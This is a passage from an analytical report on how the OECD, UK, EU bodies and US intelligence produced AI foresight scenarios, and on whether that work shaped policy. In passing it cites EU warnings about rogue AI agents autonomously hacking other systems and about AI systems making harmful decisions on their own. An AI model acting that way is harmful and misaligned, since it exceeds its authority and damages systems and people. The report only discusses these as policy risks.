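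The OECD also compares AI in 2030 to a useful assistant if progress slows, an expert collaborator if it continues, and a "human-level remote worker" if it accelerates. The last comparison could confuse British officials, because the UK's 2026 report places AI that can do most of a remote worker's tasks in its middle trajectory.

The OECD describes its contribution as "empirical foresight" on the web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the paper's range of scenarios and concludes from it that governments need contingency plans for several futures. This is a success for a foresight unit because the report gives its work a much larger audience. But it is only one advisory document citing another, and no government decision follows from it.

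The review's use of the OECD scenarios isn't an independent endorsement either, because Bengio and five members of its writing team had helped to shape them. Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, and the paper thanks the other five for their input.

### Did the UK reach the same conclusions independently?

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published three capability trajectories that look a lot like the OECD's upper three classes. The two teams shared people, evidence and phrases, so the similarity is not independent support for either set.

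Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and was one of the UK report's outside experts. So was Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had taken part in the OECD's expert group. The AI Security Institute, where Sandbrink worked, co-produced the British scenarios, whose reference list includes a 2025 paper on AI trajectories that Sandbrink co-wrote. The UK delegation had also commented on the OECD paper.

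The OECD and UK reports share some wording. In the fastest future of both reports, robots cope with "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments". In the middle one, people give high-level direction and AI works "within these bounds towards a given objective" ("those bounds" in the UK report). Both teams also imagine AI making up for its poor memory with stored knowledge and automated retraining. The UK report lists the OECD paper among its references, but the annex that describes the trajectories doesn't credit it. Hobbs may have suggested some of the wording as an adviser, or the British team may have adapted the published text.

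Both reports rely heavily on METR for evidence about task length, but the British one omits some of the detail. It states that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every seven months "across many domains". The OECD's table, which draws on the same METR research, lists doubling times ranging from two and a half months for science questions to 20 months for self-driving.

The British team had good reason to draw on the OECD's recent paper. The UK belongs to the OECD, few people specialise in this subject, and the paper addressed the same question. Sharing a starting point may also stop governments from planning for incompatible futures. But it also means that a department that finds month-long tasks in the middle of both ranges has something closer to one estimate than two. If METR's tests turn out to be a poor guide to ordinary work, both ranges will be wrong in the same direction.

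The OECD and UK scenarios differ most at the low end. The UK has no equivalent of the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, and its slowest trajectory still produces AI "substantially more capable" than that of June 2026. The British team had eight more months of evidence, which seems to explain the difference. A government that wanted a more independent check on the rest of the range would need a team that started from other evidence, such as trials of AI in real offices, and set its own range before reading the OECD's.

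## What have the EU's foresight services said about advanced AI?

The EU would be a natural place to look for a more independent range of AI futures, since it has several foresight services and its own AI law. But these services write mostly about Europe's place in the world, and they have published much less on how capable AI could become. The main bodies are:

- **The European Commission**, which proposes EU laws. Its Secretariat-General and its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), lead its foresight work. A 2020 explainer on EUbusiness describes a network for coordinating long-term policy across all the Commission's departments.
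- **The Commission's research department**, which has a foresight service of its own. It produced *Futures of Science for Policy in Europe* (2023) and orders studies from outside experts through a contract called Foresight on Demand.
- **The European Parliament**, whose research service analyses the Commission's foresight reports. Its science and technology panel, STOA, also commissions studies.
- **The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS)**, through which the EU institutions look for early signs of change together. Its 2024 report, *Choosing Europe's Future*, covers global trends to 2040.

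Foresight also has a formal place in EU lawmaking. *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union*, by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), points out that foresight is Tool #20 in the Commission's guide to preparing good legislation. Officials can therefore use it when they draft a law, but its inclusion in the guide doesn't show whether anyone has done so for AI.

### Warnings without scenarios

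The Commission has published a strategic foresight report every year since 2020, except 2024. *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (Damen, 2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, explains that these reports examine both the future and the EU's current priorities. This may be why the Commission's latest report reads more like a policy agenda than a set of possible futures.

The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, dated 9 September 2025, covers war, trade, climate, ageing, democracy and technology in 16 pages, with a few paragraphs on AI. The Commission calls AI a "force multiplier" that gives people abilities once limited to governments and experts, including ones that help with advanced bioweapons and cyberattacks. It also worries that a few global companies have too much influence over research and policy.

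The Commission wants Europe to be able to develop frontier AI safely, and to assess and reduce the risks of "misuse, malfunction or misalignment" in the most advanced models. The report mentions superintelligence once, in a list of "controversial technologies" with human augmentation, advanced ocean exploration and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). The Commission recommends precaution and global governance for all of these. It doesn't define superintelligence, suggest when it might arrive or explain what would make it dangerous. Solar geoengineering has its own box, but none of the report's four boxes on emerging developments is about more capable AI. One does consider how language models and data from people's brains could help someone steer voters.

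The 2025 report contains no scenarios. The Commission writes that AI calls for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes", but leaves this for later. It describes the report as transitional and promises that reports from 2026 onwards will explore alternative futures. It has announced that the 2026 edition will be about the future of the EU in a changing world, which may or may not cover AI.

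The imaginary labour department could take the 2025 report's advice to expect upheaval in the labour market and invest in large-scale retraining. But it couldn't use the report to test its programme for payroll clerks, because the Commission doesn't describe scenarios in which AI does half or all of a clerk's work.

In the AI passage, the Commission cites the World Health Organization on health, the International Energy Agency on energy, and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, on jobs. For the "force multiplier" claim, one of the report's most serious statements about AI, it cites an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. GO-Science had been wary of this kind of source in 2023. The Commission uses the ESPAS report elsewhere, on population and regional inequality, but cites no ESPAS or JRC work on what AI might become able to do.

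Other parts of the Commission had already made stronger predictions than the foresight report, which gave no dates. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, quotes two examples. In a 2025 speech about the budget, a few months before the foresight report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" but that she now expected this "already next year". In its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, the Commission anticipated that the next generation of frontier models could be a leap towards AGI.

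### Scenarios that take AI progress for granted

Some EU bodies have written scenarios in which AI matters a great deal, but the scenarios differ mainly in factors other than AI's capabilities. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2024), which represents employers, trade unions and civil society, chose geopolitical tension and public acceptance of AI as the two key uncertainties in its scenarios for AI in 2035. In the most favourable scenario, countries cooperate, the public welcomes AI, and the technology's development never slows.

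FRA brought together 35 experts to help write five scenarios about fundamental rights in 2040. The scenarios differ in how strong the EU's standing is and in how collaborative or hostile global relations are. FRA drew on the JRC's reference scenarios to keep its work consistent with other EU foresight. The Parliament's STOA panel commissioned a study of open science and generative AI in the mid-2030s. Researchers, publishers, funders and journalists wrote the study's scenarios about how scientists will share their work.

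These are sensible choices for the questions each body was asking. A rights agency has good reason to care more about hostile governments than about benchmark scores. But a stress test that holds AI's ability constant can't show that a policy depends on it. For example, a rule that a person must check every AI decision might work well in all of FRA's political futures and still fail once AI makes decisions faster than people can read them.

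Workshops at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, show one way to include the pace of progress in scenarios. Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026) describe the two futures for 2045 that came out of them. One has exponential growth and automation in a globally coordinated, market-driven world, and the other has slower, human-centred innovation in a fragmented world where governments lead. The weakness is that pace, coordination and the role of government all change together, so neither future combines fast AI with a fragmented world. That combination is roughly what happens in the British Take-Off scenario and is arguably the one Europe most needs to plan for.

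The most specific EU judgement about AI's limits came from a workshop on science. In July 2023, Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission vice-president, asked the Commission's scientific advisers how Europe should adopt AI in research. They invited 27 experts to Brussels that October to imagine science in 2035. SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) records that participants thought AI was unlikely to be creative by 2035, "meaning it won't come up with genuinely new ideas such as new mathematical theorems". AI was already proving new theorems by 2026.

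In the participants' most extreme scenario, only a fraction of scientists still work as they do today, and others pursue science as a hobby with AI's help. But they reached this scenario by imagining AI that tests huge numbers of ideas without coming up with any of its own. A separate axis for creativity would have let them explore what happens if AI can also come up with ideas.

### The Commission's study of AI futures

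The EU work closest to the British and OECD scenarios is a study for the Commission on what AI could mean for European research and innovation. *The futures of artificial intelligence* (Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) presents its final results, dated 4 May 2026.

*The Futures of AI*, a project page from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, describes the method. The team explored trends in AI development, mapped how far different sectors had adopted AI, and combined figures with expert opinion. Fraunhofer ISI ran a "scenario sprint", a short, structured process in which experts wrote the scenarios. It also helped to interpret the results, which the team then turned into recommendations. The four other partners included the Austrian Institute of Technology and the consultancy Technopolis.

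The project ran from January to March 2025, according to Fraunhofer ISI, more than a year before the final report. That is a long time in this field, because METR's time horizon for the best AI grew more than sixfold between April 2025 and February 2026.

Kerstin Cuhls, who organised the scenario process, explained the results in an interview with a colleague. Beckert and Cuhls, in *What can Europe's AI-future look like?*, go through five scenarios for 2040:

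| Scenario | What AI is like | What happens to Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe Leads a Unique AI Revolution | New techniques that don't rely entirely on probabilities, and more efficient training | Research funding pays off, and Europe overtakes the US and China |
| The EU Safety First Payoff in the Long Run | Trustworthy systems, each for a particular use | A serious AI accident leads to huge investment in safety, which eventually gives Europe an advantage |
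| A Rearmed EU Among the Frontrunners | Military AI, at no stated level of ability | Spending on defence, infrastructure and training takes Europe into the leading group |
| EU Attached to Transnational Global AGI and ASI Networks | Human-level AI and superintelligence (ASI), which make some decisions themselves | Europe uses services from elsewhere and builds its own on top, especially in education |
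| The Global AI Winter | AI that still makes things up and can't run critical business processes | The investment bubble bursts, stock markets crash and funding goes to other fields |

The EU scenarios range from a future in which developers never solve the problem of AI making things up, and researchers have to start again from scratch, to one in which AI far exceeds human intelligence. This range is wider than the British one for 2030, but the EU scenarios also look ten years further ahead.

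The scenarios between those ends include little about what AI can do and differ mainly in how Europe succeeds. The experts deliberately left open which techniques produce the European revolution and what kind of accident causes the turn to safety. The stories therefore don't depend on a technical guess, but an official couldn't tell from them whether AI can do a month of office work or needs someone to check each step.

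Europe catches up in three of the five scenarios, each time through considerable public effort. This is the opposite of the British policy-off approach. Such scenarios can be useful for backcasting, since they describe a desirable position and some of the steps towards it, but they are poorly suited to stress-testing. For example, the first scenario would not help the research department decide whether to fund alternatives to large language models, because it assumes that the funding works.

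Daan Juijn, who worked on *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, has since argued for a more cautious strategy. Juijn told Science|Business, in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, that new approaches deserve investment, but that Europe should assume by default that it has lost the competition to build frontier language models. Juijn sees better chances for Europe in infrastructure and AI applications. This seems a safer basis for a budget because it allows for a European breakthrough without depending on one.

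Cuhls argues that in the AGI scenario, where AI comes from stops mattering once it largely runs itself. Yet large companies own the AI and profit from it, so Europe would depend on them for nearly all skilled thinking. The Commission already worries in its foresight report that three American companies control around 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure. It is hard to see why dependence would matter less when the service is more important. Cuhls's account of the scenario also doesn't mention the danger that AI making its own decisions might make harmful ones.

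The final report presents three scenarios, so the sprint's five shouldn't be mistaken for its conclusions. Mehnert and colleagues use the three to discuss deep uncertainty about how AI will develop. They find that European organisations adopt AI unevenly, held back by fragmented markets, limited access to data, a shortage of skills and gaps in investment. They then set three priorities for research policy:

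1. acting under uncertainty;
2. strengthening competitiveness through adoption;
3. shaping a distinct European AI pathway.

The adoption priority is the easiest to defend, because Europe could gain from using today's AI better even if progress slowed, and would be better prepared if it continued. An AI winter would hurt some organisations that had rebuilt their work around AI, but better data and skills would remain largely useful. A distinct European pathway is riskier, because its value depends on whether the European approach can compete. It also fits what the Commission already wanted. In 2025 the Commission had called for a stronger innovation model based on EU values, as opposed to the American and Chinese ones. The priority may still be right, but it needs testing more than the others against a future in which foreign AI is far ahead.

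### Could this work have shaped EU policy?

The order of events rules out much of the influence one might look for:

- **June 2024:** the EU's AI Act becomes law, including its rules for general-purpose models.
- **April 2025:** the Commission publishes the *AI Continent Action Plan*.
- **July 2025:** the Commission receives the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and proposes the EU's next research budget.
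- **September 2025:** the *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* comes out.
- **October 2025:** the Commission publishes its strategy for AI in science.
- **May 2026:** *The futures of artificial intelligence* comes out.

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The 2025 foresight report and the 2026 study came too late to influence these rules. Earlier foresight work might have influenced them, but the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the issue urgent.

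The one clear citation is of policy in a foresight report. In the 2025 report, the Commission praises the Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the rules, as a promising example of a "smart and strategic" approach. The foresight team was endorsing a decision its colleagues had already made. Foresight could inform policy in future, because the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold as technology develops. Scenarios in which developers get dangerous abilities out of much less computing power would be directly relevant to that decision.

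The European Commission's *Generative AI set to transform EU economy but requires further policy action* presents a JRC report on the outlook for generative AI alongside close to €700 million in funding for using the technology in sectors such as health and manufacturing. The funding is part of GenAI4EU, a programme the Commission launched in January 2024, before the report came out, so the report can't have been the reason for it.

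If the scientific advisers' workshop influenced any policy, it was most likely the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), which prepares the way for RAISE, a shared European resource for AI in science. Two years earlier, workshop participants had imagined a European AI institute called the BRAIN Institute. A commissioner had asked for the advisers' advice, so officials were probably paying attention. But many European scientists had been campaigning for a large shared AI facility since well before the workshop. The Commission also had more conventional evidence, such as the JRC's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, which examines how AI is already speeding up work on protein structures and new materials. The workshop may have added support for an existing idea, but it is unlikely to have been decisive.

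There is good evidence that officials meant to use foresight for the research budget. The European Office of Cyprus lists eight foresight briefs that the Commission published to support thinking about the next research programme, including one on the future of big technology companies in Europe. This shows that the work reached the right officials, which is the first of the four levels of use, but not what they did with it. *The futures of artificial intelligence* came out ten months after the budget proposal. Its scenario sprint took place before the proposal, so drafts could have reached the officials writing it, and the final version could still affect negotiations or decisions about which projects to fund.

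### Does Europe lack strategic awareness of AGI?

Negele and colleagues argue that the EU isn't ready for AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They reviewed about 300 publications between July and November 2025 and concluded that such AI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They treat this window as a reason to plan rather than as a precise forecast.

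The report uses "strategic awareness" to mean the ability of European and national institutions to monitor frontier AI. In its summary of the report, the Centre for Future Generations gives several reasons for thinking this ability is uneven. Europe has no leading frontier developer, so its officials often rely on outside sources and struggle to check technical claims. The UK has built expertise in its AI Security Institute, but similar teams in the rest of Europe are still emerging. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, is comparatively well staffed but has a narrow remit and a limited budget.

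The rest of the argument is about Europe's weak position. European models are six to twelve months behind the best American and Chinese ones. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the US has roughly 75%. European start-ups attract 6% of global venture funding for AI. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, but Europe can't easily use this as leverage without a dispute with its partners. Responsibility for AI is spread across Commission departments and national governments, and defence and intelligence remain mostly national.

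The claim about awareness is too strong if taken literally. The Commission's president has talked about human-level reasoning, its action plan mentions AGI, its foresight report mentions misalignment, and its research department has funded a scenario involving superintelligence. The review also covered only publications in English, so it may have missed some national work. A better criticism is that the Commission's statements are inconsistent. In 2025 alone, a speech described human-level AI as a year away, a strategy described it as a possible result of the next generation of models, and a foresight report didn't mention it but listed superintelligence next to ocean exploration. Officials in different departments could reasonably plan for quite different futures and each cite a Commission document in support.

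Negele and colleagues propose that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which strongly influenced the Commission's agenda. Draghi had been Italy's prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Someone with similar authority would lead a team of experts, finish within months and present the results to the heads of government. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without losing its independence, how societies can prepare for shocks to jobs and security, and how to strengthen international governance.

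They recommend a report rather than immediate measures because Europe could invest too early in the wrong things, or fail to secure access to systems it can't do without. This is a good argument for agreeing on the facts first, but a single prestigious report would date quickly, as GO-Science's first scenarios did, and would be awkward to revise. A permanent team that updated a published range every six months would probably be more useful, though less impressive. *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, the EESC's opinion on the foresight report, instead calls on the institutions to commit to one long-term vision rather than "parallel or competing strategic narratives". A shared goal would help, but if the institutions also shared one expectation about AI, they could all be wrong at the same time.

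The Commission doesn't appear to have ordered the preparedness report. The nearest equivalent came from outside. A group of experts wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) between May and September 2026, without funding or direction from any EU institution. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened its senior council, whose members include the Nobel prize-winner Philippe Aghion, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center edited it. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* warns of cyber and biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and wealth and power concentrating outside Europe even if AI goes well. It has the expertise that Negele and colleagues asked for. It doesn't have a mandate from the Commission's president or a guaranteed hearing from heads of government, which were the point of copying Draghi. (The Centre for Future Generations has also tested policy options against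 several AI trajectories of its own.)

The Commission now pays more attention to the risk of rogue AI, though this may be due more to events than to foresight. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" in its opening paragraph, alongside Russian attacks, energy prices and wildfires. Fourteen months earlier, misalignment had been one word in a list of risks. At the end of November, an EU envoy gave Europe a deadline between late 2027 and mid-2028, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The research department's scenario sprint was set in 2040, so officials who share the envoy's view will need scenarios for a much nearer date.

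## What did US intelligence say about AI's future, and why did the reports stop?

The EU's foresight services have published little about how capable AI could become, but they still publish, whereas the main American series has stopped. The National Intelligence Council produced seven editions of that series, *Global Trends*, between 1997 and 2021. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, and withheld an eighth edition that the group had already drafted.

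The National Intelligence Council usually named an edition of *Global Trends* after the year it looked ahead to. *Global Trends 2025*, which is listed in the council's *Download the Book*, came out in 2008 and is not the draft that Gabbard rejected. That draft was due for publication in 2025 and probably looked ahead to about 2045.

### A report for new presidents

The National Intelligence Council timed each edition for the start of a presidential term, when officials write a new national security strategy. *Global Trends 2040*, the 2021 edition, says in its foreword that the work is more speculative than most intelligence assessments. It adds that "we do not advocate policy positions or preferences" and that the report isn't the agreed view of the US intelligence agencies.

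Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council in Barack Obama's second term, writes that secrets hardly help *Global Trends* analysts when they look more than a year or so ahead, so they have to talk to people instead (Treverton, 2021). For the 2017 edition, they reached more than 2,000 people and visited more than 30 countries, where they met students in Mexico City and entrepreneurs in Bangalore.

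The 2021 team also exchanged ideas with other governments' foresight units. The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* thank Policy Horizons Canada, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit and the EU's ESPAS network. The individual experts were mostly scholars of politics and international relations. Only a few knew AI well, such as Jason Matheny, who had founded a centre for security and emerging technology at Georgetown University. The small number of AI experts may help explain why the report has much more detail about China than about AI.

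### What the 2021 edition said about AI

AI gets about two pages of its own, in a chapter on technology. The council expected AI to become mainstream by 2040, and it was much surer about some effects than others. The table sets out the main claims in the National Intelligence Council's *Structural Forces*:

| Subject | What the council expected | How firmly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily life | AI improves almost every part of it, including health care, transport, teaching and farming | "Will", by 2040 |
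| Work | AI transforms almost all industries, creating some kinds of job and eliminating others | "Will" |
| War | Countries that build AI into their armed forces gain strong advantages | "Will" |
| Defences against AI | Militaries find ways to confuse an enemy's AI | "Likely" |
| Surveillance | Authoritarian governments use more data to monitor and even control people | "Likely" |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches or exceeds a person's ability to understand and learn | "May", with no date |
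| Runaway AI | AI threatens life on a global scale | "Low-probability", with no figure |

In ordinary US intelligence assessments, "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent. If the council used the word that way here, someone could eventually score the claims about surveillance and defences against AI. The claims in the first three rows are vague enough that few outcomes would contradict them. For example, AI could "transform" an industry by making its workers a little faster or by replacing nearly all of them, and the council doesn't say which it meant.

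Runaway AI appears once, near the end of the chapter, in a list with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The council calls these "anthropomorphic" risks, presumably meaning anthropogenic, or caused by people. The chapter recommends identifying such dangers early and preparing for them, but it doesn't explain how runaway AI might come about or what anyone could do about it.

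The National Intelligence Council's *Technology* chapter (PDF version) includes a chart that runs from 1970 to 2060. It starts with aeroplane autopilots and anti-lock brakes, followed by spam filters and facial recognition, and then autonomous vehicles. All of these count as narrow AI, which performs one specific task. AGI comes later, with a note that its "emergence and capability are unclear". The chart does not include systems that do many different tasks moderately well, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, an early example, nine months before the report came out.

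The more serious problem is where the National Intelligence Council put AI in the report. *Global Trends 2040* has three parts, each less certain than the one before. The first covers "structural forces" (population, the environment, the economy and technology), which the council chose partly because it could make projections about them "with a reasonable degree of confidence". The second covers how people and governments might respond, and the third contains the scenarios.

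Population belongs in the first part, since almost everyone who will be working in 2040 had already been born by 2021. AI fits there much less well, since the technology chapter begins with a warning that timelines are uncertain and that the path from basic science to a transformative use can be hard to see. The council treated AI as a structural force, which made it part of the background to every scenario. The UK's Government Office for Science and the OECD later built their scenarios around the very different ways AI's abilities could develop.

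The council also departed slightly from its rule against policy advice in this chapter, which states that countries and companies "will need to focus on education and retraining" to benefit from AI without high unemployment. Few people would object to this recommendation.

### Five scenarios, none of them about AI

The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* grew out of three questions. How severe are the world's shared challenges? How do countries and other groups deal with each other? What do governments put first? These are the report's critical uncertainties, and none of them is about technology. They led to five scenarios:

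| Scenario | The world in 2040 |
| --- | --- |
| Renaissance of Democracies | The US and its allies lead a revival of open democracies |
| A World Adrift | Nobody enforces international rules, and China is the leading power but doesn't dominate |
| Competitive Coexistence | The US and China trade heavily while competing for influence and technology |
| Separate Silos | Globalisation has broken down into self-sufficient economic and security blocs |
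| Tragedy and Mobilization | After a global food catastrophe, the EU and China lead sweeping action on climate and poverty |

AI matters most in "Renaissance of Democracies", one of the National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040*. In it, the success of Covid-19 vaccines persuades democratic countries to work together on AI, biotechnology and other research. Ten years of breakthroughs then produce an economic boom, which pays for better public services and restores trust in government. By the mid-2030s the US and its allies lead the world in AI, robotics, energy storage and several other technologies. But *Scenarios for 2040* never describes what this AI can do, and the plot would still work with a different technology in its place.

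In A World Adrift, rich countries can't afford enough research after years of debt and climate disasters, and the National Intelligence Council concludes that "technology fails to provide solutions". Competitive Coexistence has rival American and Chinese camps, and the Chinese one relies on public surveillance technologies. The council doesn't mention AI by name in either scenario.

In these scenarios, the pace of innovation varies together with politics, with breakthroughs accompanying democratic success and technological failure accompanying Western decline. The scenarios would have been little help if the Pentagon had wanted to decide in 2021 whether a person should approve every action by its cyber defences. That decision depends on how quickly and reliably AI will be able to attack, and on whether a hostile country has it. Renaissance of Democracies gives the best AI to friendly countries,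 and the other scenarios don't specify what AI can do.

The scenarios also have policies built into them. Renaissance of Democracies depends on American public-private partnerships, American leadership and a campaign against corruption. That makes it a reasonable starting point for backcasting, but officials couldn't use it to see what those policies add, because the story already assumes they work.

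In mid-2021, Treverton, a friendly critic who had run the series, thought the 2021 report should have included a set of wild cards. His suggestions included the US breaking apart, the use of nuclear weapons, and the sudden collapse of Russia or Saudi Arabia. He didn't suggest one about AI, such as a sudden jump in its abilities.

The previous edition gave technology a slightly larger part. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* (2017) warned that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adjust. In Islands, one of its three scenarios alongside Orbits and Communities, new technologies transform work and trade while voters turn against globalisation, and governments struggle to keep people secure. Four years later, the council had moved the disruption of work into the background.

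The 2017 team also wrote a five-year outlook alongside the longer one, which probably suited AI better than a single time horizon. Treverton says that *Global Trends* looked about five to ten years ahead, whatever the date on the cover.

### Why did Gabbard close the group?

Gabbard announced the closure on 20 August 2025 as part of a reorganisation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) called "ODNI 2.0". In its press release, ODNI (2025) promised to shrink by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. The office had nearly 2,000 staff when Gabbard took over in February and would end up with about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*.

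ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the changes gives the reasons for closing the Strategic Futures Group:

- The group had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for".
- Members of a "deep state" inside the intelligence agencies had used it to push a partisan agenda.
- Gabbard's team had reviewed the 2025 draft and found that it violated professional standards of analysis.
- The draft pushed political aims that conflicted with every one of the president's priorities for national security.

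Cost doesn't seem to have been an important reason for closing the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI estimated annual savings of $7 million to $40 million from each of four other changes, but gave no figure for this one. It also defended the cuts to its centres for foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats by saying that other officials already did the same work, but it didn't make this argument about the group. By ODNI's own account, then, the closure left nobody obviously responsible for long-range foresight.

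Paul Pillar, a former senior US intelligence officer, called the accusations nonsensical. In The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, he argued that hardly any other intelligence product is so detached from current policy debates. The reports look 15 to 20 years ahead and describe problems that governments may face, but they don't propose solutions. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the series ever pursued a political agenda and said Gabbard's attack on the staff was "basically offensive and wrong", according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. According to the same article, former officials told The New York Times that warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

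Pillar's argument is strong but slightly overstated. A report can avoid recommending anything and still have political weight, because its writers choose which problems to cover. In one scenario from the 2021 edition, climate disasters cause a famine, and the EU and China organise the response while the US plays a lesser role. The scenario contains no advice for an American president, but it's easy to see why an administration that promotes oil and gas would dislike it.

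Still, ODNI has so far made a weak case. The fact sheet doesn't say which professional standards the draft violated or quote any of it. Its only specific complaint, that the draft contradicted the president's priorities, is an objection to the draft's conclusions. A foresight report that could never contradict those priorities wouldn't be worth writing. If the analysis was poor, Gabbard could have sent it back for revision or given it to other analysts on the council, which still exists. Closing the whole team suggests that the subject matter was the bigger problem, although outsiders can't be sure without reading the draft.

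### What did the draft say about AI?

Nothing public shows how the draft treated AI. ODNI didn't mention AI when it explained the closure, and the former officials who spoke to the press talked about climate change. The team wrote most of the draft after ChatGPT came out, so AI probably took up more than two pages and might have become a critical uncertainty. That is a guess, as is any suggestion that the draft's AI content contributed to the closure.

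It is also unclear whether Congress or anyone else has formally asked for the draft. Congress's intelligence committees could request it and would have a good argument for publishing it, since the council wrote earlier editions for the public. A journalist or researcher would find it harder to obtain, because American freedom of information law often lets agencies withhold drafts.

Restarting the series would take years. The council spent three years on research for the 2021 edition, so a team would have had to start work around the beginning of 2026 to have a new edition ready when the next president takes office in January 2029.

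### Did earlier editions change any policy?

There is little evidence that *Global Trends* influenced policy. Treverton, who had good reason to give examples, calls it a "brand" that officials, scholars and business people look to, but he doesn't name any decision it changed.

Treverton writes that if the council had sent its colleagues a long secret document about the distant future, they would have thanked it warmly and never opened it. A public report gets press coverage, and then senior officials ask their assistants "what the devil is the NIC up to?" He launched the 2017 edition at a day-long event at a museum in Washington for this reason. Even the first of the four levels of use, officials reading the work, took some effort to reach.

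Pandemics are the best test, because the National Intelligence Council had clearly warned about them. In *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, the council recalls that earlier editions had forecast new diseases and even imagined pandemic scenarios, though it admits that it "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive a pandemic could be. Treverton says that one edition described almost exactly what happened with Covid-19, but that the pandemic still "came as a surprise." Pillar also cites pandemics as a success for the series. The council did foresee the risk, and its warnings may have led some officials to prepare more than they otherwise would have, but nobody has documented this.

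In 2015, Treverton also checked how well *Global Trends 2015*, published at the end of 2000, had held up. He thought it had done "pretty well" but had relied too much on straight-line projection, at a time when globalisation looked rosy. This is one former chairman's impression, and he gave no list of claims or scores. He was also judging accuracy, and a report can be accurate without anyone acting on it.

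Oddly, the clearest case of a senior official acting on an edition of *Global Trends* is Gabbard's decision to withhold one.

### Who does this work now?

The closest thing to a replacement, at least for AI, is in the Defense Department. Congress required it to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The provision became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the members as "top brass", and they include the second-in-command of each of the main armed services. The law's text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee a very different job from that of the Strategic Futures Group:

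| | *Global Trends* | Steering committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the work | Analysts, with advice from outside experts | The deputy defence secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officials |
| Subject | The whole world | Advanced AI and its military uses |
| AGI | Mentioned as a possibility | A main task, including the technologies that could lead to it and whether adversaries are pursuing it |
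| Policy advice | None | Writes the department's policy and strategy for advanced AI |
| Publication | A public report about every four years | One report by 31 January 2027, public except for any classified annex |
| End date | Closed in August 2025 | 31 December 2027 |

The committee's members can act on what they learn, which is a large advantage. The British government's foresight manual advises involving decision-makers from the start, and here they do the writing themselves. If the committee concluded that AI might soon act too fast for a human commander to override, the deputy secretary could change the department's rules without first persuading another office to read a report.

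This arrangement also has a drawback, because the people assessing how AI might develop will have to defend the department's AI plans, some of which are already under way. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo stating that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". A committee of his subordinates may find it awkward to describe a future in which that judgement was wrong.

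The law also doesn't require scenarios. The committee must analyze the "forecasted trajectory" of advanced AI over several time horizons, and it could do that with a single forecast. That would be much less useful for stress-testing than even three short, contrasting accounts of how AI might develop.

It isn't clear how much the committee has done. In *The NDAA*, a legal analysis from July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public evidence as of 30 June that the department had set up the committee on time or that the committee had met. The department doesn't have to announce either. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it might hold just three or four meetings before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to junior staff, who would write something that meets the legal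 requirement and leave the difficult disagreements for later. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing on the department's plans. More such letters would probably help, especially in 2027, when the committee will continue for 11 months with no further deadlines.

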